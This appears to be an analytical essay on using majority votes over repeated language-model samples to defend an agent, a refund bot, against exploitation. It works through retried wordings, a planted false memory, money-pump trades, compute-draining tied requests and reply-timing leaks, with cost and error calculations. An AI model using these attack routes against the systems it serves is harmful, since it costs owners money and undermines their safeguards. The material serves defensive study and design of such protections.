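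The refund agent would be exposed if it compared whole messages. Suppose it always approves in the words "Refund approved" but words every refusal differently, and it breaks ties at random. At q = 0.1, two approvals among eleven runs are enough for approval to win. The calculated chances are:

| Votes (k) | Approval wins, counting exact wording | Approval wins, counting outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
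| 3 | 11% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 15% | 0.86% |
| 11 | 34% | 0.03% |
| 21 | 65% | 0.00014% |

When the agent counts votes by exact wording, every extra vote helps the customer, even though the agent still refuses his claim in nine runs out of ten.

*SMSR* tested this difference against a planted false memory. A company assistant built on Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions about company policy, such as how large an expense needs approval from the chief financial officer. It answered each question five times, each time reading a random selection of its stored memories. Two voting methods then counted the same five answers. In one set of 15 scenarios, the false claim won 93.3 percent of the time when only identical strings counted as the same answer, the same rate as with no defence. It won 13.3 percent of the time when a second program labelled each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the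 system counted the labels.

Fifteen scenarios are too few to measure the size of the effect. The 37.8 percent given earlier comes from 450 trials of the label count, so the 13.3 percent from the fifteen scenarios was unusually low. The experimenter didn't repeat the exact-string count, but its result can be estimated roughly. Each run reads five of eleven memories, so it sees the false one with probability 5/11. If every run that sees it repeats the claim in identical words and all other answers differ, the false claim wins about 79 percent of exact-string votes and 41.5 percent of label counts. The counting rule therefore makes a large difference, though probably not the sevenfold one in the first set.

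The remedy is to reduce every run to one of a few fixed outcomes before counting. Free-text answers need a judge for this, and SMSR used a language model. A stronger model gave the same labels to 97.6 percent of 84 answers, but no human labelled the answers. The judge is also a new target, since an attacker may find a harmful answer that it labels as harmless.

The choice of categories can also change the result of the vote. Suppose the agent refuses a bad claim in 40 percent of runs and offers a full, half or quarter refund in 20 percent each. Refusal leads if each outcome counts separately, but payment leads with 60 percent if all three offers count as "pay". An owner who cares most about preventing bad payments can combine the safe outcomes and keep the risky ones separate. The same rule will sometimes block an honest claim when the runs offer refunds of different amounts.

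### Tasks that call for random choices

On some tasks the best policy is to act unpredictably, and voting removes the randomness. Suppose the refund agent should send a random 10 percent of claims to a human for checking. If it decides whether to send each claim by majority vote over eleven samples, it sends only about one in 3,400, and a dishonest customer has little reason to fear a check.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, studied a similar problem in which a security patrol inspects one of four servers at a time. An attacker who knows how often the patrol visits each server attacks the one it visits least, and succeeds unless the patrol is there. The attacker's chance of success is 1 − p_min, where p_min is the probability that the patrol visits that server. The patrol does best by visiting all four equally often, which limits the attacker's chance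 of success to 75 percent.

Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to choose each server with equal probability and called each model 1,024 times. All three chose some servers far more often than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C in 70 percent of calls, B in about 30 percent, and A and D almost never. From the measured frequencies, they calculated that the attacker would succeed 96.6 percent of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9 percent against the other two models. They did not test majority voting.

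Voting would strengthen these preferences. With Gemini 3.1 Pro's frequencies, eleven votes would send the patrol to server C about 92 percent of the time and cut its visits to B from 30 percent to about 8 percent. An attacker could then safely choose B as well as A or D. Voting also amplifies smaller biases. If a patrol visits one of two servers 55 percent of the time, an attacker who targets the other succeeds in 55 percent of attempts. This rises to 63 percent with eleven votes and 84 percent with 101. A patrol would stay equally unpredictable only if it had no preference and broke ties at random.

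Changing the temperature did not solve the problem in the researchers' other tests, in which Qwen3 models tried to draw random numbers. But the strongest models could turn a random number supplied from outside into a choice with the right probabilities. The owner can therefore let an ordinary random-number generator make the choice, and use the vote only to decide what the probabilities should be. If the model has to turn the number into a choice, every run in the vote should receive the same number, because with different numbers the vote would again favour the most common choice. The attacker must not be able to see the number.

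## Does voting make an agent's preferences consistent?

Voting makes an agent's choices consistent if its samples scatter around a single ranking of the options. If the samples mix several rankings, voting can create a cycle that no single sample contains, and extra votes make that cycle more certain. Both results come from calculations. Studies of language models find consistent choices in some settings and cycles in others, but they do not include anyone trying to exploit the model.

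### How a trader profits from a cycle

An agent has a preference cycle if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No ranking fits these choices, because whichever option came first would lose to one of the others.

Suppose the shop's agent trades used phones and will pay $5 to swap a phone for one it prefers. It holds phone A. A trader offers C for A and $5, then B for C and $5, then A for B and $5. The agent accepts all three swaps, so the shop ends up with the phone it started with and $15 less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

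Philosophers call this a money pump. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the argument to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses such arguments to defend each axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. A common objection is that an agent with foresight would see where the trades lead and refuse them, although *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* notes that philosophers have challenged this objection. The objection hardly applies to an agent that treats every offer as a new request, because such an agent neither expects the next offer nor remembers the last one.

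### When votes settle on one ranking

Suppose the agent has an underlying ranking of phone A, then B, then C, and each sample compares two of them with some random error. If the better phone in every pair wins more than half of the samples, a vote on each pair converges on the better phone, and the three results give the ranking. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), a method for cleaning up AI judgments before developers train other models on them, similarly requires that each judgment is right more than half the time, that a true ranking exists and that cycles come mainly from random error.

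The general condition for votes to avoid a cycle is weak stochastic transitivity. If P_AB is the probability that one sample prefers A to B, the condition is that

P_AB ≥ ½ and P_BC ≥ ½ together imply P_AC ≥ ½

for every three options. It does not require individual samples to be consistent with each other.

### When votes create a cycle

Now suppose each sample ranks the phones in one of three orders, ABC, BCA or CAB, with equal probability. The agent might rank them by price in some runs, by battery life in others and by camera quality in the rest. Each sample is consistent, but A is ahead of B in two of the three orders, B is ahead of C in two, and C is ahead of A in two, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

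If the agent draws fresh samples for each pair, one sample per pair produces this cycle with probability (2/3)³, or 30 percent. With eleven samples per pair, the majority vote picks the favoured phone with probability 0.878, and the cycle appears 68 percent of the time. The table compares this with random error around the ranking ABC. In both cases the favoured phone in each pair wins two thirds of the samples, and the cases differ only in whether A or C is favoured when the agent compares those two.

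| Votes per pair | Chance of the cycle, random error around ABC | Chance of the cycle, three equally likely orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 14% | 41% |
| 5 | 13% | 49% |
| 11 | 9% | 68% |
| 21 | 5% | 84% |
| 101 | 0.03% | 99.9% |

The table leaves out the opposite cycle, which is less likely in both cases.

A trader who can repeat refused offers can complete a round of three swaps even if the agent's preferences have no true cycle. If the agent takes one sample per offer and makes random errors around the ranking ABC, it accepts C for A one time in three, and the trader needs six offers on average to complete a round. The average rises to about ten offers with eleven votes per offer and about 3,700 with 101 votes. Voting therefore protects an agent that has one underlying ranking. If the agent mixes the three orders, voting helps the trader by reducing the average from 4.5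 offers per round with one sample to 3.4 with eleven votes and 3.0 with 101.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace the paradox to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writing on church elections and to Condorcet, who described it as a paradox of voting. In *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953), McGarvey proved that majority votes among people with consistent preferences can produce any pattern of pairwise results. The majority votes can therefore be inconsistent even when every sample is consistent.

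May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, applied the idea to a single person. Someone who judges options on several criteria, and prefers whichever option is ahead on most of them, can have circular preferences for the same reason that an electorate can. An agent whose samples weigh different criteria can have them for a similar reason. Researchers dispute how often people have such preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that there is still no unambiguous evidence of them in individuals.

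A mix of consistent orders can produce a cycle even when the majorities are smaller than two to one. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, give an example with majorities of 60 percent. Eleven votes per pair would produce that cycle 43 percent of the time, and 101 votes about 94 percent.

Another of their examples shows a risk in voting over reworded copies of a request. Suppose the agent's samples divide as follows:

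| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Second wording | 20% | 90% | 0% |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% |

A large vote on the first wording gives the ranking ABC, and a large vote on the second gives BCA. If the agent divides its votes equally between the two wordings, the majorities form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

### Linked yes-or-no judgements

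A similar problem arises when an agent combines facts to reach a decision. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a court of three judges that must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts only that the contract was valid, another accepts only that the defendant's conduct would break such a contract, and the third accepts both. A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable.

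The refund agent could go wrong in the same way if it votes on each step before deciding. Suppose it should pay only if the customer bought the item from the shop, returned it in time and received it faulty. Each run rejects just one of these conditions, and a third of the runs reject each one. Every complete run therefore refuses the claim. But if the agent takes eleven fresh votes on each condition, each condition passes with probability 0.878, and the agent approves the claim 68 percent of the time. With 101 votes per condition, it approves the claim almost every time.

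Voting on steps can greatly reduce independent errors, but in this case it leads the agent to approve a claim that no single run would approve. The agent could also vote on the complete decision and refuse payment when the two results conflict. It would then reject some honest claims that one of the two methods would have approved.

List and Pettit prove that no voting procedure meeting a few modest conditions can always turn consistent individual judgements into consistent collective ones. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting does produce consistent judgements if the individual views line up along one dimension. For example, the refund agent's runs might differ only in how strict they are, with the lenient runs accepting every condition that the strict ones accept. The majority would then agree with the middle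 run on every question, so its judgements would be consistent because that run's are.

### Cycles in language models

Several studies have found few cycles. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, asked ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to choose between simple gambles, such as a 7 in 24 chance of $5 and an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75. They collected 60,000 choices using ten random seeds. Only one of 300 tests gave substantial evidence against weak stochastic transitivity, the condition under which votes avoid cycles. They did not count inconclusive tests as violations.

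*Utility Engineering* (2025) measured how often a model's preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle. The rate fell as models got larger and was below 1 percent for the largest. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found that cycles were rare in economic choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking for each of seven models and four subjects. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices not used to fit them.

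Even when few groups of three options contain a cycle, many larger sets can. Seven options contain 35 groups of three, so if 1 percent of groups have a cycle, up to 35 percent of seven-option sets could have at least one. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four models compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. The average rate of cycles was low, but each model produced at least one cycle on between a third and a half of the documents.

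Wasson and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether more votes would remove cycles. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, for example a boy setting traps to kill stray cats or a woman spraying graffiti on a courthouse. Each model judged 12 sets of seven violations, which differed in how serious the violations were and in which one of each pair appeared first. The researchers read the model's output probability for each answer directly, so their data show which option would win a vote of unlimited size.

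In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable choices formed a single ranking. In the other 24 they contained a cycle, and extra votes would make that cycle more certain. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in ten of its 12 sets. Even consistent sets often contained pairs whose two options had similar probabilities of being chosen, and the model made every choice with at least 90 percent probability in only eight of the 60 sets.

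Only 13 sets fitted any mix of consistent rankings, so the three-order example cannot explain most of the inconsistency. The order of the two options probably contributed, since swapping them changed the ranking or the pattern of cycles in 26 of 30 comparisons. The experiment required models to answer without reasoning first, so it does not show how they behave when they reason.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking. But none of these average rankings matched the model's choices in any single set. An owner who pools different requests could therefore conclude that an agent is consistent when its answers to particular requests are not.

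Chawla and colleagues instead repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in danger from a self-driving car, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly all cases, the researchers rejected the idea that a model had one ranking with random error, even when they kept the prompt and the order of the options fixed. A mixture of up to five rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to place Denver third among 50 large US cities by population in some of its rankings and 41st in its most common one.

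Their test is stricter than checking for cycles among majorities. If a model usually prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. A model that prefers A to B and B to C 80 percent of the time, but A to C only 70 percent of the time, fails the test, even though majority votes would still produce the ranking ABC. But some of the failures were real cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

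Many of the reported inconsistencies arise when the options are close. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used models to compare other models' answers to the same instruction. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments violated transitivity on 4 percent of instructions when the answers came from models of clearly different ability, and on 8 percent when the models were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21 to 23 percent, regardless of how similar the models were. Both judges ran at temperature zero, so their judgments had little randomness for a vote to average out.

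*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding that ties cause 85 to 90 percent of transitivity violations. Some definitions of a violation include ties. *TrustJudge* (2025), for example, counts a violation when a judge prefers A to B and B to C but rates A and C as equal. Such judgments are inconsistent, but they are harder for a trader to exploit, because an agent that considers two phones equal has no reason to pay for a swap.

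A model can also be stable without being consistent. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, had three small models choose which of two people or households should get housing help or emergency care first. Qwen2.5-7B's rankings varied least from run to run on all four datasets, but it had the most cycles on three of them. Llama-3-8B had the fewest cycles on all four. Voting makes the agent's decision on each pair more stable, so if those decisions form a cycle, the cycle becomes more stable too.

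Combining different models may make the resulting preferences more consistent. *Who can we trust?* (2026) found that inconsistencies in individual models' judgments tended to average out when researchers pooled the judgments. This is not guaranteed, since Condorcet's paradox shows that majority preferences can be inconsistent even when every voter's are consistent.

### Ways to prevent cycles

The agent could rank all the options in each run and then adopt the most common ranking. That ranking is always consistent, but it may go against the majority on some pairs. If ABC wins in the three-order example, the agent prefers A to C even though two thirds of its samples rank C above A.

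The agent also has to keep the winning ranking between offers. If it holds a new vote each time, each of the three orders wins a third of the time, however many votes it counts. The trader then needs 4.5 offers per round, as he would without a vote. With long lists, few runs may agree on the whole order, since even seven options have 5,040 possible orders. Pokharel and colleagues also note that models' rankings are sensitive to the list's length and the order in which items appear. Voting on complete plans has similar drawbacks, although it keeps the parts of a plan compatible.

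Another approach is to score each option separately and choose the one with the highest average. In the three-order example, giving 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third produces an average of 1 for every phone. These equal averages mean the agent has no overall preference, and the owner can tell it not to pay for a swap unless the difference in averages is clearly larger than chance would produce. Preferences based on these averages cannot form a cycle as long as the agent keeps its scores fixed.

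However, scores can conflict with the choices a model makes directly. Following a fitted ranking that predicts 94 percent of choices would still mean overriding about one choice in 18. The scores may also conflict with each other. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for different items and what payment would make that person indifferent to exchanging one for another. The payment should equal the difference between the two prices, but the researchers found that no single set of values could faithfully reproduce the models' answers.

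The agent could instead store its decisions and use them to settle later ones. If it has already chosen A over B and B over C, it chooses A over C without another vote. This prevents cycles, but it gives the earliest questions too much influence. In the three-order example, an agent that uses many votes per comparison ends up with the ranking ABC if it compares A with B and then B with C, but with BCA if it compares B with C and then C with A. A trader who controls the order of the offers can therefore choose the ranking.

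List and Pettit describe the same difficulty in a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, it must either accept what its earlier decisions imply or revise one of them. An agent that never revises its decisions stays consistent, but a mistake in an early vote carries over into every later choice that depends on that vote.

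## How much computing does the defence cost?

A majority vote over eleven answers uses up to eleven times as much computing as a single answer, on every request, whether or not it is an attack. In the refund example, it also multiplies the attacker's mean number of attempts by about 340. Whether the owner benefits overall depends on how much an exploit costs, what share of requests are attacks and who pays for the failed attempts. An agent that samples only until one answer has a large enough lead gets at least the same protection with less than half the samples.

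The computing figures below are calculations. The savings researchers report come from tests of accuracy or of agreement with a larger vote, none of which involved an attacker.

### The price, memory and delay of one vote

Commercial AI services usually charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for the tokens it writes, including its reasoning. Meyerson and colleagues therefore calculate the price of one sample as

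c_in × n_in + c_out × n_out

where n_in and n_out are the numbers of input and output tokens, and c_in and c_out are their prices. If the agent makes k separate calls, it pays this amount k times. If the service can read the input once and reuse it, the price of the vote is

c_in × n_in + k × c_out × n_out

Reusing the input keeps the votes independent, unlike sharing a sampled stretch of reasoning.

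Suppose a service charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The refund agent writes 2,000 tokens per run. The table compares a short input, such as the claim and the return policy, with a long one that includes the customer's whole history.

| Input | One answer | Eleven answers, input read each time | Eleven answers, input read once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens | $0.026 | $0.286 | $0.226 |
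| 50,000 tokens | $0.12 | $1.32 | $0.32 |

If the long input is read once for all eleven votes, they cost less than three times as much as one answer. With the short input, they still cost nearly nine times as much, because most of the money is spent on reasoning.

Running the votes at the same time also takes memory. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written. With the short input, a single run ends up storing results for 5,000 tokens, while eleven simultaneous runs that share the input store results for 25,000 in total.

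If the agent waits for all eleven runs, the vote takes as long as the slowest one. If one run in 20 takes more than a minute, the probability that at least one of the eleven does is 1 − 0.95^11, or 43 percent.

The agent can avoid much of this delay by stopping once the remaining runs can't change the result. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) proves that a trailing answer needs at least as many further calls as the votes it lacks. When there are only two possible answers, six matching answers settle an eleven-vote majority. At q = 0.1, an agent that samples one answer at a time therefore needs 6.7 samples on average instead of 11. An agent that starts all eleven runs together can reply after six matching answers and cancel the rest, though it still pays for whatever the cancelled runs have written.

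### Who pays for the failed attempts

With eleven votes, a customer seeking a $50 refund profits only if each attempt costs less than 1.5 cents. With a single sample, the limit is $5. The customer now needs about 3,400 attempts on average, which would take about 56 hours by hand at a minute each, and few people would do that for $50. But a program that submits the claims automatically may cost almost nothing to run.

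If requests are free, the shop pays for all the computing. With the short input, 3,400 attempts at 22.6 cents each cost the shop about $760, compared with 26 cents for ten attempts without a vote. A customer who never gives up would therefore cost the shop more with the vote than without it, since the computing costs far more than the refund. The vote saves money only if it makes attackers give up, or if they make a limited number of attempts anyway. A fee of 23 cents per request would shift the computing cost to the attacker, but honest customers would pay it too.

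### Choosing the number of votes

Suppose the agent handles T requests a month, a share a of them are attacks, each extra sample costs s, and each successful exploit costs the shop L. Leaving out the cost of reading the input, which is the same for any number of votes, the monthly cost is

T × (k × s + a × L × q_k)

Going from k votes to k + 2 is worthwhile if

2s < a × L × (q_k − q_(k+2))

The total traffic T affects the size of the bill but not the best number of votes, which depends on the share of requests that are attacks. If honest traffic grows while the number of attacks stays the same, that share falls and the shop should use fewer votes.

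A shop might get 100,000 requests a month, of which 1 percent are bad claims for $50 refunds. Taking eleven votes per request instead of one, at 2 cents a vote, adds $20,000 to the monthly bill. It reduces the expected loss from bad refunds from $5,000 to about $15, so the shop spends four times what it saves. Even three votes cost slightly more than they save. If each bad refund cost the shop $5,000 instead, nine votes would give the lowest total cost.

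This rule leaves out two benefits. Voting also corrects mistakes on honest claims, which the agent wrongly refuses 10 percent of the time. If each wrong refusal costs the shop a dollar in complaints and staff time, this benefit alone justifies three votes. The rule also treats the number of attacks as fixed, but some attackers will stop when the attack no longer pays. If each attempt costs an attacker 10 cents and a refund is worth $50, the attack loses money on average once q_k is below 0.002, which nine votes achieve.

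The owner could also spend the money on a better model. Five votes at q = 0.1 fail with probability 0.0086, the same as one answer from a model with q = 0.0086. That model is the better choice if it costs less than five times as much per answer. Meyerson and colleagues, however, chose GPT-4.1-mini with voting for their million-step puzzle, because they calculated that the more expensive reasoning models would have cost more in total even with no mistakes.

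Estimating q costs money as well. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe work out how to divide a testing budget between more requests and more runs per request. If each request has a fixed cost c_p, each run costs c_r, and r is the correlation between runs when requests are pooled, the best number of runs per request is about

√((c_p / c_r) × (1 − r)/r)

In the refund example r is 0.09, so the owner gets the most precise estimate of the average q by running each wording about twice with the short input and seven times with the long one. Finding wordings with q above one half takes more runs per wording, because two runs are too few to tell a q of 0.4 from one of 0.6.

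### Sampling until one answer is ahead

A fixed number of votes wastes samples on easy requests. The agent can instead keep sampling until one of the two answers leads by h votes. Meyerson and colleagues used this rule, which is a form of the sequential probability ratio test, a 1940s statistical method for deciding between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible.

The chance of a wrong result follows from pairing up sequences of answers. Take any sequence that ends with approval ahead by h votes, and swap every approval for a refusal and every refusal for an approval. The new sequence ends with refusal ahead by h. The original contains h more approvals than refusals, so its probability is (q/(1 − q))^h times that of the swapped one. Since this holds for every pair, it also holds for the totals:

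P(approval wins) / P(refusal wins) = (q/(1 − q))^h

One side eventually wins with probability 1, so the two probabilities add up to 1. With p = 1 − q as the probability of refusal, the chance that approval wins is

e = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^h)

The mean number of samples comes from the average size of the lead. Each sample moves refusal's lead up by one with probability p and down by one with probability 1 − p, so the lead grows by 2p − 1 per sample on average. When sampling stops, the lead is h with probability 1 − e and −h with probability e, which averages h(1 − 2e). The mean number of samples is therefore

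h(1 − 2e) / (2p − 1)

At p = 0.9 and h = 3, the lead rule has an error of 0.0014 and takes about 3.7 samples on average. A five-vote majority has an error of 0.0086 and takes 3.3 samples on average if the agent stops as soon as three answers agree. The lead rule therefore cuts the error to about a sixth while using less than half a sample more on average.

| Lead needed (h) | Error at q = 0.1 | Mean samples at q = 0.1 | Fixed votes for the same error or less | Mean samples at q = 0.5 |
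|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.012 | 2.4 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 3.7 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.00015 | 5.0 | 13 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.000017 | 6.2 | 17 | 25 |

The agent can run some of the samples in parallel. For h = 3, it can start three runs at once and, if they disagree, add two at a time until one side leads by three. This uses no more samples than drawing them one at a time. At q = 0.1, the first three agree 73 percent of the time, and the agent needs 1.4 rounds on average.

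The savings change the best choice for the shop. The table below assumes 2 cents per sample and q = 0.1, and leaves out the cost of reading the input. Its first column is a × L, the share of requests that are attacks multiplied by the loss per exploit.

| Loss at stake per request | Best fixed vote | Cost per request | Best lead | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 1 | $0.070 | 2 | $0.055 |
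| $5 | 5 | $0.143 | 3 | $0.082 |
| $50 | 9 | $0.225 | 4 | $0.108 |
| $500 | 13 | $0.310 | 5 | $0.133 |

The first row is the shop where 1 percent of claims are bad, at $50 each. A fixed vote did not save money overall there, but requiring a lead of two votes does. In the other rows, the lead rule roughly halves the total cost.

Meyerson and colleagues ran the vote on a million moves, requiring a lead of three votes to decide each one. As expected, the first three rounds of sampling used nearly all the computing, and the number of undecided moves then fell exponentially, though one move took 18 rounds.

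### Requests that run up the bill

An evenly split request needs the most samples on average. At q = 0.5 the average lead doesn't grow, so the formula above gives zero divided by zero, but the average number of samples can be found from the square of the lead. If the lead is x, the next sample makes it x + 1 or x − 1 with equal probability, and the average of (x + 1)² and (x − 1)² is x² + 1. The squared lead therefore rises by one per sample on average. Sampling stops when the squared lead reaches h², so the agent takes h² samples on average.

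With h = 4, an evenly split request takes 16 samples instead of five. With h = 10, it takes 100 instead of 12.5. Someone who wants to cost the shop money, rather than get a refund, could look for wordings that split the vote evenly and submit them repeatedly. Under the Beta(1,9) distribution used earlier, about one random wording in 100 has q between 0.4 and 0.6.

If the agent takes a long time to refuse a claim, the claim probably came close to approval, so an attacker who times the replies can tell which wordings are worth developing. He could use the same information to search for a wording with q above one half. The agent's owner could hide this information by sending every reply after the same delay, but this would slow down the easy requests.

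A cap on the number of samples limits the computing used per request. Suppose the agent needs a three-vote lead, stops after 15 samples, and refuses if neither side has that lead by then. About one ordinary request in 10,000 reaches the cap undecided, compared with 13 percent of requests where each sample is equally likely to approve or refuse. Refusing at the cap can't increase the number of bad approvals.

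The agent can also use fewer samples on attackers' claims by requiring a smaller lead to refuse than to pay. Suppose it pays when approvals lead by four and refuses when refusals lead by two. A bad claim with q = 0.1 succeeds with probability 0.00015, the same as when both sides need a lead of four, but takes 2.5 samples on average instead of five. An honest claim that the agent approves in 90 percent of runs still takes about five samples, but the agent now refuses 1.2 percent of such claims instead of 0.015 percent.

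### What adaptive methods save

Researchers have developed many rules for stopping a vote early. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) introduced one of the first, Adaptive-Consistency, which stops sampling once the answers so far agree strongly enough. Across 17 datasets and three language models, it needed two to four times fewer samples than a vote with a fixed number of samples, and average accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points.

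Later methods divide samples among questions. Feng and colleagues designed Blend-ASC for a batch of questions with a fixed total number of samples. It ranks the questions by two measures of confidence and gives the next sample to the question that most needs it. It first uses Adaptive-Consistency's measure, which works well with few samples, and gradually shifts to one that is provably efficient with many. On average it needed 6.8 times fewer samples than ordinary self-consistency.

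Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *PETS*, tested their method on the GPQA science questions. When it had all the questions in advance, it gave the same answers as an unlimited vote with up to 75 percent fewer samples than dividing samples equally among the questions. When questions arrived one at a time, as refund claims do, it used up to 55 percent fewer. In that case the method draws four answers to each question and uses their split to decide how many more to draw.

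These methods are designed for good average results, which can conflict with defence. Feng and colleagues show that if the owner knew every question's answer distribution, the best division of a limited budget would give no samples to the closest ties, which are what an attacker looks for, because the same samples would reduce the average error more elsewhere. Blend-ASC could have the opposite problem, since someone who submits many uncertain requests might draw samples away from everyone else's. A separate limit for each request would prevent that.

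Another way to save samples is to use the model's probabilities. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, discard very improbable chains of reasoning, then add up the probabilities of the remaining distinct chains that lead to each answer. On four sets of mathematics problems, the method matched ordinary self-consistency with at least 50 percent fewer samples. The method works only if the owner can see the probabilities of the tokens the model writes.

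Zhou and colleagues also separate the error that more samples can remove from the error they cannot. If the model gives an answer with probability p, and n samples provide an estimate of p, the mean squared error of that estimate as a guide to whether the answer is right is

p(1 − p)/n + (p − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a wrong answer with p = 0.6, the first term falls from 0.24 with one sample to 0.02 with eleven, while the second stays at 0.36. A cheaper way of sampling affects only the first term.

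### Certificates for the most common answer

The lead rule's error depends on q. With h = 3, the error is 0.0014 at q = 0.1 but 0.35 at q = 0.45. The owner usually doesn't know q for a new wording. Some methods give a guarantee that holds for any q, but they need more samples.

*Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) presents the Martingale Majority Certificate. In a simplified version with two answers, the agent starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.8 when a sample favours the leading answer and by 0.2 when a sample favours the other. If the two answers are equally likely, the average multiplier is 1, so the score does not tend to grow. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the score has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100, however often the agent checks it. The agent can therefore stop sampling as soon as the score reaches 100.

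Eight matching answers in a row are enough, since 1.8^8 is about 110. At q = 0.1 the agent needs roughly 13 samples on average, over three times as many as for a lead of three. It needs more because it has to rule out a near tie that the owner with a known q could ignore. The full method adjusts the multipliers as it goes. It also compares the leader with all the answers outside the top two combined, and stops only when the leader passes both tests. Close votes are expensive, because the number of samples needed is approximately

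2(p₁ + p₂) ln(1/ε) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where ε is the permitted error and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top two answers.

The measured savings were modest. On MATH-500, with a limit of 100 samples and a permitted error of 10 percent, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 74.9 samples per problem and was as accurate as with the full 100. With a limit of ten, it averaged 9.7. When the method reaches its limit, it returns the leading answer without a certificate, so a refund agent should treat an uncertified approval as a refusal.

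In *CITE*, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) test an answer chosen before sampling begins, without needing a list of possible answers. Their method certifies the answer only when it is clearly ahead of its closest rival and clearly more probable than any answer that has not yet appeared. The second condition matters for free-text answers, where the most probable answer might not appear in the first few samples. Their example is hospital triage, where a wrong certificate could delay a patient's treatment.

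For the refund agent, approval is the natural answer to test for, because only payment needs a guarantee. But if refusal is the most probable answer, the test should almost never certify approval, and the agent would keep sampling until it reached its cap. It would then use the most computing on the claims it ought to refuse. A second test for refusal would let it stop earlier.

The guarantee covers one attempt, and each new attempt gives the attacker another chance. To keep the total risk over 1,000 attempts to 1 percent, the owner has to set the permitted error per attempt to 1 in 100,000. At q = 0.1, the simplified certificate then needs just over 30 samples on average, while an owner who already knows q needs only 19 fixed votes.

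Both methods assume independent samples, and both certify only that an answer is the model's most probable one. Ota and colleagues state that this does not guarantee the answer is correct. If the agent approves a bad claim in 80 percent of runs, a certificate for approval is valid even though the shop loses money on the claim.

### Training a model on its own majority answers

An owner can also run the votes during training instead of on every request. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers each training question several times, and training rewards the answers that match the majority, so nobody has to supply the right answers. Afterwards, the agent may need only one sample per request.

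Cordero-Encinar and Duncan calculate the ideal result of training when a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor, which is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the factor is 10, the odds of refusing a typical bad claim rise from 9:1 to 90:1, so q falls from 0.1 to 0.011. For a wording with q = 0.6, where approval is the majority answer, q rises to 0.94.

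Training would have to multiply the odds by about 376 to match an eleven-vote majority at q = 0.1. It would then remove the delay and save ten samples, or 20 cents, per request. If the training cost $10,000, it would pay for itself after 50,000 requests.

Training can make a single answer almost as accurate as a vote. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 47.1 percent of MATH-500 problems with one answer and 62.2 percent with a majority vote over 100 answers. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan trained it on the same problems, without their solutions, using a reward for a clear majority. Afterward, it solved 84.5 percent with one answer and 85.6 percent with a vote of 100, so voting added about one point instead of 15.

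Training on majority answers also strengthens wrong majorities. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which rewarding a wrong answer makes it more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. Wrong majorities also became much more frequent as questions got harder. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a model trained on majority answers to competition mathematics became consistent in its answers faster than one trained on the true answers, but without a matching gain in accuracy. Small majorities are especially unreliable as training labels. *RESTRAIN* (2025) found that as the leading answer's share of the vote fell, its chance of being right fell almost in proportion.

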